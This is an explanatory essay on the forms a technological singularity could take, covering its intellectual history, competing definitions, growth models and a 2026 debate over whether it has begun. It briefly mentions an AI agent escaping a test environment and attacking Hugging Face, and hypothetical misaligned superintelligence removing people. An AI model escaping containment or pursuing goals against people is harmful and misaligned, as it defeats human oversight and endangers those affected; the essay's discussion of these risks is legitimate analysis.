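# The forms a technological singularity could take, and the criteria for judging them

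## What "technological singularity" means and where the idea came from

A technological singularity is a hypothetical technology-driven change so large that human affairs could not continue as before. People disagree about whether it will come, when, and what would cause it. Most writers on the subject expect the cause to be artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms human minds and then speeds up its own improvement. The term is imprecise, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of what the process would be. Four authors did most to shape the idea, and they differed over what would happen and whether to look forward to it.

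### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a fellow mathematician who had worked on early electronic computers and died the year before. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. This acceleration seemed to them to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they always had.

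That sentence gives little support to what others later built on it. Ulam was paraphrasing, he gave no date for the conversation, and he mentioned no thinking machines. He told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste, though he still had time for changes (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). He also did not record whether von Neumann liked the prospect. Just before the remark, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, and a page later he mentions that von Neumann had expected a calamity soon after the Second World War. The remark is therefore hard to read as hopeful, though nothing in it proves the opposite.

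The idea was older. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", and later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

Neither Adams nor von Neumann tied the acceleration to machines that think. Alan Turing came closer in 1951, when he suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician Irving John Good then worked out a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), reasoning that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over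 the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good (1962) added a sketch of how to get there. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, go on at much greater expense to that of a human baby, and with a little more effort reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

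Later writers mostly quote the version of the idea in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would be better at it than people are. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which intelligent systems build more intelligent systems at a rising rate. The argument gives a reason to expect a second and a third generation, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and whether the process would be an "explosion" depends on both.

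Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be relying on the machine for advice on controlling it, and would need it to cooperate before they could make it do so.

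Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, built on Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. To avoid vagueness, he added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could arise: computers that become awake and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

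Vinge based his expectation of a break on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can run through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would leave humans behind in the same way, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential, because without them people would get only a glut of technical riches.

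He was unsure whether to welcome the singularity. Although he was optimistic about technology, he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. His best case was a golden age in which humans became their own successors and lived as long as they liked. The worst included extinction, which he thought might not be the most frightening possibility. He doubted that anyone could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that outlaws it only lets others get there first.

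Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but the latest date he gave was 2030. An essay in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) discusses his forecast alongside a report from the AI company Anthropic that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. The essayist thinks AI may be close to improving itself without human supervision. Writing most of the code under human direction falls short of what Vinge described, but his forecast could still prove right, and the evidence for it has grown stronger.

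*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the idea its widest audience. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and people to merge with their machines in the decades after. His date for the singularity, 2045, is the best known (Los Angeles Times, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*). Vinge foresaw the end of the human era, but Kurzweil held that the new civilization would still be human, because its machines would derive from human minds and most people's thinking would run partly on them.

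Kurzweil called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", but he mostly welcomed it. He expected people to live as long as they wanted and outgrow the limits of their bodies and brains, though he granted that the same powers would also serve destructive impulses. He dated the singularity to the point when a year's new computing hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why the great disruption should happen then and not in the early 2030s, when his forecasts already include dramatic changes.

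### The basic terms

Current writers usually split Good's ultraintelligent machine into two stages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 was far from an AGI, which could also do the organizers' accounts and write a decent newspaper report of the match. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Vinge warned against picturing it simply as a faster human. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might still gain no human insight from a thousand years of a dog's experience.

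A feedback loop is a process whose results go back in as causes. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again, which quickly produces a howl. Kurzweil described an economic loop, carried out by people, in which cheaper computing attracts more money for research that makes computing cheaper still. Good had in mind a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help.

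Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time. Kurzweil's example is a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the lake and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. Three doublings before that, seven-eighths of the lake was still open water. People who judge a trend by what they can see today tend to misjudge this kind of growth.

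Takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as fairly rapid, but the word doesn't specify a speed. A transition completed within three months would be a fast takeoff, and one that took forty years would be a slow takeoff.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers, its users or humanity want. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in his endorsement of Russell's *Human Compatible*, describes misalignment as machines doing what people ask but not what they intend. A hospital might tell a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might do so by removing the sickest patients. Good called for alignment in 1959, before it had a name, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

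### Two borrowed images

The word "singularity" was borrowed from mathematics and physics, and some of its associations from those fields are misleading here. A simple mathematical example is the function 1/x. When x is 0.1, the result is 10, and when x is 0.001, it is 1,000. As x shrinks towards zero, the result grows past every finite number, and at zero the function has no value.

Kurzweil uses this picture but does not mean literally that progress will become infinite on a certain day. He says growth rates would stay finite but become so large that they would look like a rupture to unenhanced humans. The exponential growth he relies on has no mathematical singularity, since a quantity that doubles every year is finite in every year. (Hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, does become infinite at a finite date, at least in theory.) An exponential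 curve also has no particular point at which it turns steep. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", but changing the graph's vertical scale moves the knee to a different year, so the curve's shape cannot be used to determine when the singularity is due.

The other image is the black hole, which, according to the equations of gravity, has a singularity of infinite density at its centre. The centre is surrounded by an event horizon. No light escapes from inside this surface, so nobody outside can see what happens within. By analogy, humans could not foresee what would happen after the arrival of minds greater than their own. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, attributes to Vinge the reasoning that one must be at least as smart as an agent to predict it.

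People may be able to predict some things about life after a singularity even if they cannot understand the minds that shape it. Similarly, a club chess player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can say with some confidence who will win. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes a similar argument, that people could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how posthuman minds would behave without understanding their thoughts. Kurzweil also believed that humans can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and Vinge, despite saying that old models would have to be discarded, went on to describe minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. Kurzweil expected people who merged with their machines to follow events that would baffle everyone else, so the limit on understanding would differ between observers, unlike the horizon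 of a black hole, which no outside observer can see past.

The image also misleads in a way that matters more for judging the future, because it implies that people can't influence the outcome. Anything that crosses an event horizon falls towards the centre, whatever it does. Vinge thought the singularity would come if it was possible, but he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He held that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes more likely than others.

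### Path, end state and criterion

If people can influence the outcome, it helps to distinguish the path of the change from its end state. The path includes what drives the change, how fast it goes, and how many companies or countries take part. The end state is the world that results. The early authors often mixed the two. "Intelligence explosion" describes a path, while "the human era will be ended" describes an end state so vaguely that it could mean extinction or a world where humans live on in comfort under minds greater than theirs.

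The same path can lead to opposite end states. Suppose a company's AI system designs a better successor, that successor designs a better one still, and eighteen months later the company has a superintelligence. If the superintelligence pursues what people would want on reflection, it might cure most diseases and end poverty. If training left it with slightly wrong goals, it might treat people as an obstacle and remove them. Computing power, the speed of research and the number of rival firms could be exactly the same in both cases until the last months. Good said in 1959 that the explosion he described could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

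Judging whether an end state is good requires a criterion as well as a full description. People most often use welfare (how well lives go), control (who or what steers the future) and distribution (how wealth and power are divided). Kurzweil, for example, pictures superhuman intelligences as devoted servants of people who decline to merge with machines. Satisfying these people's needs and desires would take only a trivial part of the intelligences' capacity. By the standard of welfare, the unenhanced might do very well. The picture is less comforting by the standard of control, since nearly all the capacity to shape the future would lie with minds whose plans the unenhanced could not follow. It does not settle how wealth and power would be distributed, because servants who meet every need might still answer to a handful of owners.

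Vinge doubted that such judgements would still apply after the singularity. He thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on separate, unchanging minds that communicate little, and the later minds would be nothing like that. He may be right about how those minds would see it. But people have to choose the initial conditions before the singularity, and Vinge himself judged from that position when he hoped that humans who stayed as they were would be treated benignly.

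## Whether the singularity is one event or several kinds of change

Writers use "the singularity" to mean very fast economic growth, machines smarter than people, a future that nobody can foresee, and several other things. If these changes would all happen together, the differences between them hardly matter. But if one could happen without the others, someone who welcomes the singularity and someone who dreads it may be thinking of different changes and not actually disagree.

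### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term, five of them about growth. "Accelerating change" means that technology grows exponentially or faster, and that the economy and society change with it. "Self-improving technology" explains this acceleration by the fact that better tools make it quicker to develop the next ones. "Infinite progress" is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, find plausible. In a "complexity disaster", systems become more productive but less stable as they grow more complex, until a crisis forces them onto a different course. In one of his examples, a model of cities, bigger cities create more wealth per person and so grow faster, but they run short of resources unless innovations arrive in time, and each innovation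 has to come sooner than the last. The "inflection point" is the point on an S-shaped curve where growth begins to slow.

Two meanings of "singularity" concern minds. "Emergence of superintelligence" requires only that technology creates minds smarter than ours, by any route and at any speed. An "intelligence explosion" is the loop I. J. Good described, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which then do the same.

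The remaining two concern a break with the past. "Prediction horizon" is Vinge's idea that people cannot foresee what follows very rapid change or the arrival of superhuman minds. A "phase transition" is a shift to a new form of organization. Biology has had several, as when single cells joined into larger organisms, specialized, and came to depend on the whole. Some theorists expect people to become parts of a super-organism in a similar way.

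Sandberg complains that many writers conflate these meanings, and notes that even Vinge's essay uses several. He thinks the elements "likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel", which allows for more than one kind of singularity.

### Three schools and their strong claims

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, divided views of the singularity into three schools. For each school, he distinguished a modest core claim from a stronger one.

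The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

The event horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. Its core claim is that minds that improve on ours will make the future different in kind, not just more technologically advanced. Its strong claim is that Vinge's limit on prediction is total, so the future after such minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable.

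Members of the intelligence explosion school hold that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of their claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

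The three core claims support one another. A person can easily believe that change speeds up because it feeds on itself, that smarter minds would strengthen the feedback, and that life afterwards would be very strange. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can make such a forecast. If there is an intelligence explosion, the forecast will be far too low, because the curve comes from decades in which engineers designed chips at the speed of human thought. The strong claims about the horizon and the explosion also conflict, though less obviously, because anyone who says that the ascent will be fast and will continue until it nears physical limits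 is already predicting something about a world with superhuman minds.

All these conflicts concern the time after the first superhuman minds arrive. A forecaster can use smooth curves to predict when that will happen and still agree with Vinge that the curves are useless afterward. But a forecaster who accepts Vinge's view can't consistently make precise forecasts for the decades that follow.

Yudkowsky leaves out some of the meanings on Sandberg's list. He objects that the inflection point, when progress is fastest, is only a definition, and he asks what would follow from it. One consequence is that if that point has already passed, most forecasts of a singularity are wrong. Sandberg cites an attempt to fit an S-shaped curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925.

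### The argument for several kinds

Contradictory claims can still be about the same event, just as two doctors can disagree about one illness. The case for several kinds of singularity therefore needs a separate argument. Its first premise is that two definitions name different things if a possible history satisfies one and not the other. Its second is that there are such histories. If both premises are true, at least some of the definitions name different things.

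A possible history is a coherent account of how events could go, whether or not it is likely. Four cases are enough to test the second premise.

The first is what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, in which machines improve at a steady rate and pass the human level without accelerating. Suppose, on an invented scale, that nearly all people score between 95 and 105, and that the best machine starts at zero and gains five points a year. It scores below that range for nineteen years, then passes through it in two and keeps improving. This looks like a sudden jump to people who pay little attention to machines that are worse than everyone, although the machine improved at the same rate throughout.

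The second case is an economy of copied minds, which the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. Engineers learn to run human-level minds as software and copy them like any other program. The workforce then grows as fast as factories can build computers, and the economy might double in months, even though no mind is cleverer than a bright person today.

In the third case, people improve their own brains without building advanced AI, and the improved people design the next, better round of improvements. This is the kind of loop Good described, but without his ultraintelligent machine.

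In the fourth, knowledge grows exponentially at first and then levels off as it nears a limit. This could happen if nature contains only a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. The resulting society could be very advanced and still contain no superhuman minds.

| Case | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | Ultraintelligent machine | Prediction horizon | Inflection point |
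|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines pass humans at a steady rate | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Economy of copied human-level minds | Yes | No | No single mind | No | Unclear | No |
| Human enhancement without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Growth that speeds up, then levels off | At first | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The entries apply to the cases only as described, and some are open to dispute. The entry "probably" depends on the assumption that people cannot foresee what greater minds would do, which is doubtful for broad outcomes. A million copied minds working together at high speed might outperform every human institution, in which case the whole system would count as a superintelligence. Still, each definition fits at least one case and does not fit another, so the second premise seems sound.

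The first premise needs more care, because two descriptions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "The commander of Apollo 11" and "the first person on the Moon" both refer to Neil Armstrong, even though Buzz Aldrin could have climbed down the ladder first. The four cases show that the definitions of the singularity differ in meaning, but they cannot show that the future will contain several separate events, because that depends on what causes what.

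### The argument for one event

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Eden (2016) argues that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores would be meaningless for them. The second is acceleration in the growth of some quantity. The third is discontinuity, a turning point in human history that may take a few hours or several decades.

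This claim depends heavily on the word "careful". A steady takeover by machines involves no acceleration, and an economy of copied minds needs no superintelligence. Sandberg calls the first a "linear singularity", which counts against any reply from Eden that no careful writer would call these singularities. And if an account counts as careless whenever it lacks one of the features, the claim is true by definition.

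Accounts of the singularity also differ in which quantity accelerates. Eden lists accounts in which it is intelligence, computing power per dollar, the output of goods and services, or the flow of energy. Two accounts can therefore both include acceleration and have little else in common. For example, computing could become cheaper at a rising rate while the economy grew no faster than before.

The causal links between the changes support the idea of a single event better than definitions do. Superintelligent researchers would speed up technology, and faster technology would bring still more capable minds. Together, these changes would make the world so unlike the present that a break in human affairs would follow. A singularity could be one event in the way that a thunderstorm is. Wind, rain and lightning can each occur without the others, but a thunderstorm brings all three because the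 same rising air produces them.

Some of these causal links could fail. Superintelligent researchers might still have to wait for slow experiments and for factories that take years to build. Growth could level off before anyone created a superhuman mind. An intelligence explosion inside the AI laboratories might leave daily life largely unchanged for a long time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies would have to redesign the way they work, governments would have to develop expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems. In that case acceleration and superintelligence could precede the discontinuity by years. The causal argument makes it likely that the features would occur together, but Sandberg is still right that they would "not necessarily" do so.

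In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) offers a different test based on a system's complexity, which he measures by the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of it. The figure is about 0.0002 watts for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain, 28 for a laptop and 8,200 for a modern fighter jet. Over nearly 14 billion years, systems with higher values have appeared at an increasing pace. Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity "is indeed near" if the term means an evolutionary milestone, but he doesn't think it will matter more than earlier ones, such as the origin of life or the birth of language.

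Eden's description of Chaisson as someone who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity is not quite right. Chaisson says he does not claim that machines are smarter than humans, and his measure could hardly support that claim, since the fighter jet scores more than 500 times as high as the brain. He also thinks the universe has had a great many turning points and that this one is nothing special.

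This is a weak objection to the claim that the singularity would be a break in human affairs. An event can be one among many in the history of the universe and still be decisive for those it affects, as the asteroid impact was for the dinosaurs. Chaisson's chapter is more useful against the assumption that the three features must occur together. He documents acceleration over billions of years but finds nothing in his data that shows whether machines will surpass people, merge with them or live alongside them.

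Eden divides the singularity into two scenarios. In one, software minds surpass human beings, and in the other, which he calls intelligence amplification, people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. He links the AI scenario to one of the greatest threats to human existence and the amplification scenario to the end of disease, ageing and hunger, and he concludes that "singularity" is an ambiguous term. Eden's three shared features are little help in judging whether a singularity is desirable without knowing which kind is meant, just as it is hard to judge a sudden change of government without knowing whether it was an election or a coup.

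His division makes the singularity easier to judge, but he matches scenarios to outcomes too neatly. AI that served people well could also end disease, and enhanced people might treat everyone else badly. The future Kurzweil predicts includes both superintelligent software and enhanced people.

### A moment or a period

The introduction to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as "an event or phase", which leaves open whether it would last hours or decades.

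The Industrial Revolution didn't happen on a particular day, though historians can date individual steps such as a patent for a steam engine. People who lived through it noticed a new mill or cheaper cloth, and life in Britain changed enormously between 1750 and 1850. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects AGI to amount to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. If the original took about eighty years, his version would take eight, which is short but still a period rather than a single event.

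Whether a singularity would be unique also depends on the definition. Sandberg notes that, in Hanson's account of economic history, the arrivals of farming and industry were earlier singularities in the sense of phase transitions. No singularity in the sense of superintelligence had occurred when Sandberg wrote.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, replace the singularity with a continuous process in which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology. They date the start of this process to the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago, and suggest that visitors to the library of Alexandria may have felt something similar to what people feel now. This may fairly describe a long trend, but a process that covers the whole of human history cannot be the break that Ulam and von Neumann discussed.

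A single change can also include both a moment and a period. The first time an AI system designs a better successor without human help could have an exact date, while the effects on how people live might take decades to spread.

### The dispute over whether it has arrived

These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026, when several heads of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. In February, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reported that Musk saw its beginning in a website where AI agents talked to one another. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the remark to an incident days earlier, when an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging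 Face. Musk made the same claim in response to a post that mentioned the attack.

The most striking evidence came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and announced the next day that the steps were valid.

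On 22 November Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He was replying to a post about the proof, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day. As quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he said that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

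Musk and LeCun were arguing about superintelligence, which has to extend to nearly every cognitive task. The proof is very strong evidence about mathematics but much weaker evidence about running a company or negotiating a treaty. A human mathematician also worked on it. LeCun was right to ask about breadth, but his examples are less convincing because driving and handling objects depend on sensors and bodies as well as thought. NDTV quotes readers who replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

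LeCun's reply has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a system that could not drive a car or imitate a cat could still start one if it was good enough at AI research. Yudkowsky, whose essay lists him as an advocate of the explosion school, took the same proof as a warning about what might come soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Yudkowsky compared the news to a company announcing it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade. In August Axios had reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

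The proof also does not show that the future has become unpredictable. Yudkowsky says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Their forecast was nine years off, but Sandberg remarks that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. In the general sense of the word, the singularity had clearly not arrived by November, since most people's lives were continuing as before.

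Altman's claim is harder to refute because he means a gradual change. In a 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he described a transformation in which one new capability after another becomes routine. On this view, people could be in the middle of it while their daily lives still seem normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with Kurzweil's unmistakable break and notes that each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has begun. Such a standard is weak because almost anything meets it. Musk has announced the singularity in connection with chatting agents, a security breach and a mathematical proof, all of which impressed people but otherwise have little in common.

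Some sceptics apply their own tests. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that neither happened in the attack on Hugging Face. None of Sandberg's nine meanings strictly requires this. A superintelligence that only followed people's instructions would fail Jackson's test, however much it changed the world.

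Even the news reports on the dispute define the term differently. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Quiroz-Gutrierrez describes it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point when people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. The singularity may well have begun by the first definition, since Anthropic says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI. It has not begun by the second, at least on the evidence of a proof in one field. Whether it has begun by the third depends on which people are trying to keep up.

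### Which change people would be choosing

Whether "the singularity" is desirable depends on which kind of change is meant, its likely result and the alternatives. Someone with an incurable disease might want medical research to speed up a hundredfold without wanting any mind on Earth to be far cleverer than a human. That person can consistently favour the singularity in one sense and oppose it in another.

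The four cases in the table also raise different worries. If machines pass humans at a steady rate, the obvious worry is who will be in charge afterwards. In an economy of copied minds, the worries are whether the copies can suffer and what happens to everyone else's wages. With human enhancement, much depends on who can get it. If growth levels off, there may be little new to fear, but many of the benefits Kurzweil promised might never come.

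Whether people can choose some of these changes and reject others depends on how closely the changes are linked. A government might allow AI that speeds up drug research and forbid AI that designs its own successors. If acceleration and superintelligence are only loosely connected, this policy could succeed, and it would make sense to judge each change on its own merits. If each causes the other, the policy would at best delay superintelligence, and anyone who wanted the faster research would have to accept the superhuman minds that came with it. The causal argument makes a connection likely but does not establish how strong it is. Growth without superintelligence may be possible, but people who want it need to explain how they would stop one from leading to the other.

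## How fast growth could become, and what would drive it

Technology helps people develop more technology, and the strength of that feedback determines whether growth slows, holds steady or runs away. Sandberg compares the possibilities with one short equation:

X′ = gX^φ

X stands for the level of knowledge, X′ for the speed at which it rises, and g for a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up learning. If φ is 1, a society that knows twice as much also learns twice as fast. If φ is 0.5, it learns only 1.4 times as fast, and if φ is 1.5, it learns 2.8 times as fast.

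The table gives an invented example in which knowledge starts at 1 and g is 0.1.

| Feedback (φ) | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 400 | Infinite |

All three societies start with growth of 10% a year. With the weakest feedback, growth has slowed to 5% by year 20. With φ at 1, it stays at 10%, which is ordinary exponential growth. With the strongest feedback, it reaches 20% in year 10 and 200% in year 19. This is hyperbolic growth, given here by X = 1/(1 − t/20)², where t is in years. In year 20 the bracket equals zero, so X is infinite.

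### What the infinity means

No society will know or produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop describing the world before year 20. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, which give infinite results in extreme conditions but work very well elsewhere. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The curve matched the past well, but actual population has been below it since about 1970, and a little over eight billion people were alive when the date passed.

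Some economists treat the infinity as a reason to reject such equations. Sandberg describes a paper that assumes knowledge can neither become infinite nor start from zero at a finite date. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, so the paper concludes that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time. A formula for a falling stone is useful even though it fails when the stone hits the ground.

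The infinity also matters less than it seems to. If φ is 1.01 in the example above, the equation reaches infinity only after 1,000 years, and by then even ordinary exponential growth would have produced a number with 44 digits. Physical limits would have stopped both long before. To predict the next few decades, it is more important to know how quickly growth speeds up and how far it can go before something stops it.

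Sandberg's review includes the economist Michael Kremer's explanation of why population growth was roughly hyperbolic for so long. Kremer assumed that more people have more ideas, that better technology feeds more people, and that population always rises until most people live at subsistence level. Under these assumptions, the percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. A population twice as large therefore adds four times as many people each year, which corresponds to φ = 2.

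The loop broke when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. AI could restore the loop if computers can do a researcher's job, because companies could then use extra output to buy more computers to do research.

### Two kinds of explosion, and growth that levels off

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. For example, an economy's growth rate might double every ten years, from 2% a year now to about 2,000% a year after a century, and its output would still be finite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the bottom row of the table.

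Small changes in assumptions can turn one type into the other. An explosion is Type I if the growth rate of knowledge rises with the logarithm of knowledge, and Type II if it rises with the square of that logarithm. It's hard to see how anyone could use historical data to distinguish such similar equations. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several versions of Vinge's idea that computers would take over the work of improving computers, and most of them reached infinity. Kurzweil objected that he saw no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. In his view, the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, which would give a Type I explosion.

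Growth could also speed up in absolute terms and then level off. The standard equation is the logistic one, X′ = r(K − X)X, in which X is the amount of knowledge, r sets the pace, and K is a ceiling, such as the total of useful facts about nature. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000. When knowledge reaches 10, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, and it falls to half only when knowledge reaches 500. Someone who measures growth early on therefore has almost no way of knowing that there is a ceiling, let alone how high it is.

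Technology as a whole can keep growing after one technology reaches its limit. Sandberg cites François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found that growth in fields such as power and manufacturing was faster than exponential, though it was made up of many smaller curves that each levelled off. Steam engines stopped improving, for instance, but engineers moved on to other machines. Exponential growth in the use of physical resources must still end eventually, because even a civilization that expanded into space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

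Robin Hanson estimated world output over the last two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fit the figures better than one hyperbolic curve. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years after they began to farm, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition took less time than a single doubling had taken before it, and made growth more than a hundred times faster.

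After another speed-up of that size, the economy would double every one to three weeks. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, Hanson's figures put the next speed-up some time in the twenty-first century. This is thin evidence for a forecast, because it relies on only two past speed-ups and very rough estimates of prehistoric output. But it does show that the world economy once grew too slowly for anyone to notice, and that the present rate is not a natural maximum.

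### Where the extra intelligence would come from

Farming and industry changed how people used land and energy. In most accounts of the next speed-up in growth, the new resource is intelligence. Vinge describes four possible routes to greater intelligence, through computers, networks, links between people and computers, and biology.

Some routes would produce much faster growth than others, even if all of them led to minds greater than ours. A child with an improved brain needs about twenty years to grow up and train as a scientist, so each round of biological improvement would take decades. An implant might shorten this, but surgeons would still have to fit it in one person at a time. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a computer program and everything it has learned in minutes. A network of people and machines falls in between, because its software can improve quickly but its human members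 can't.

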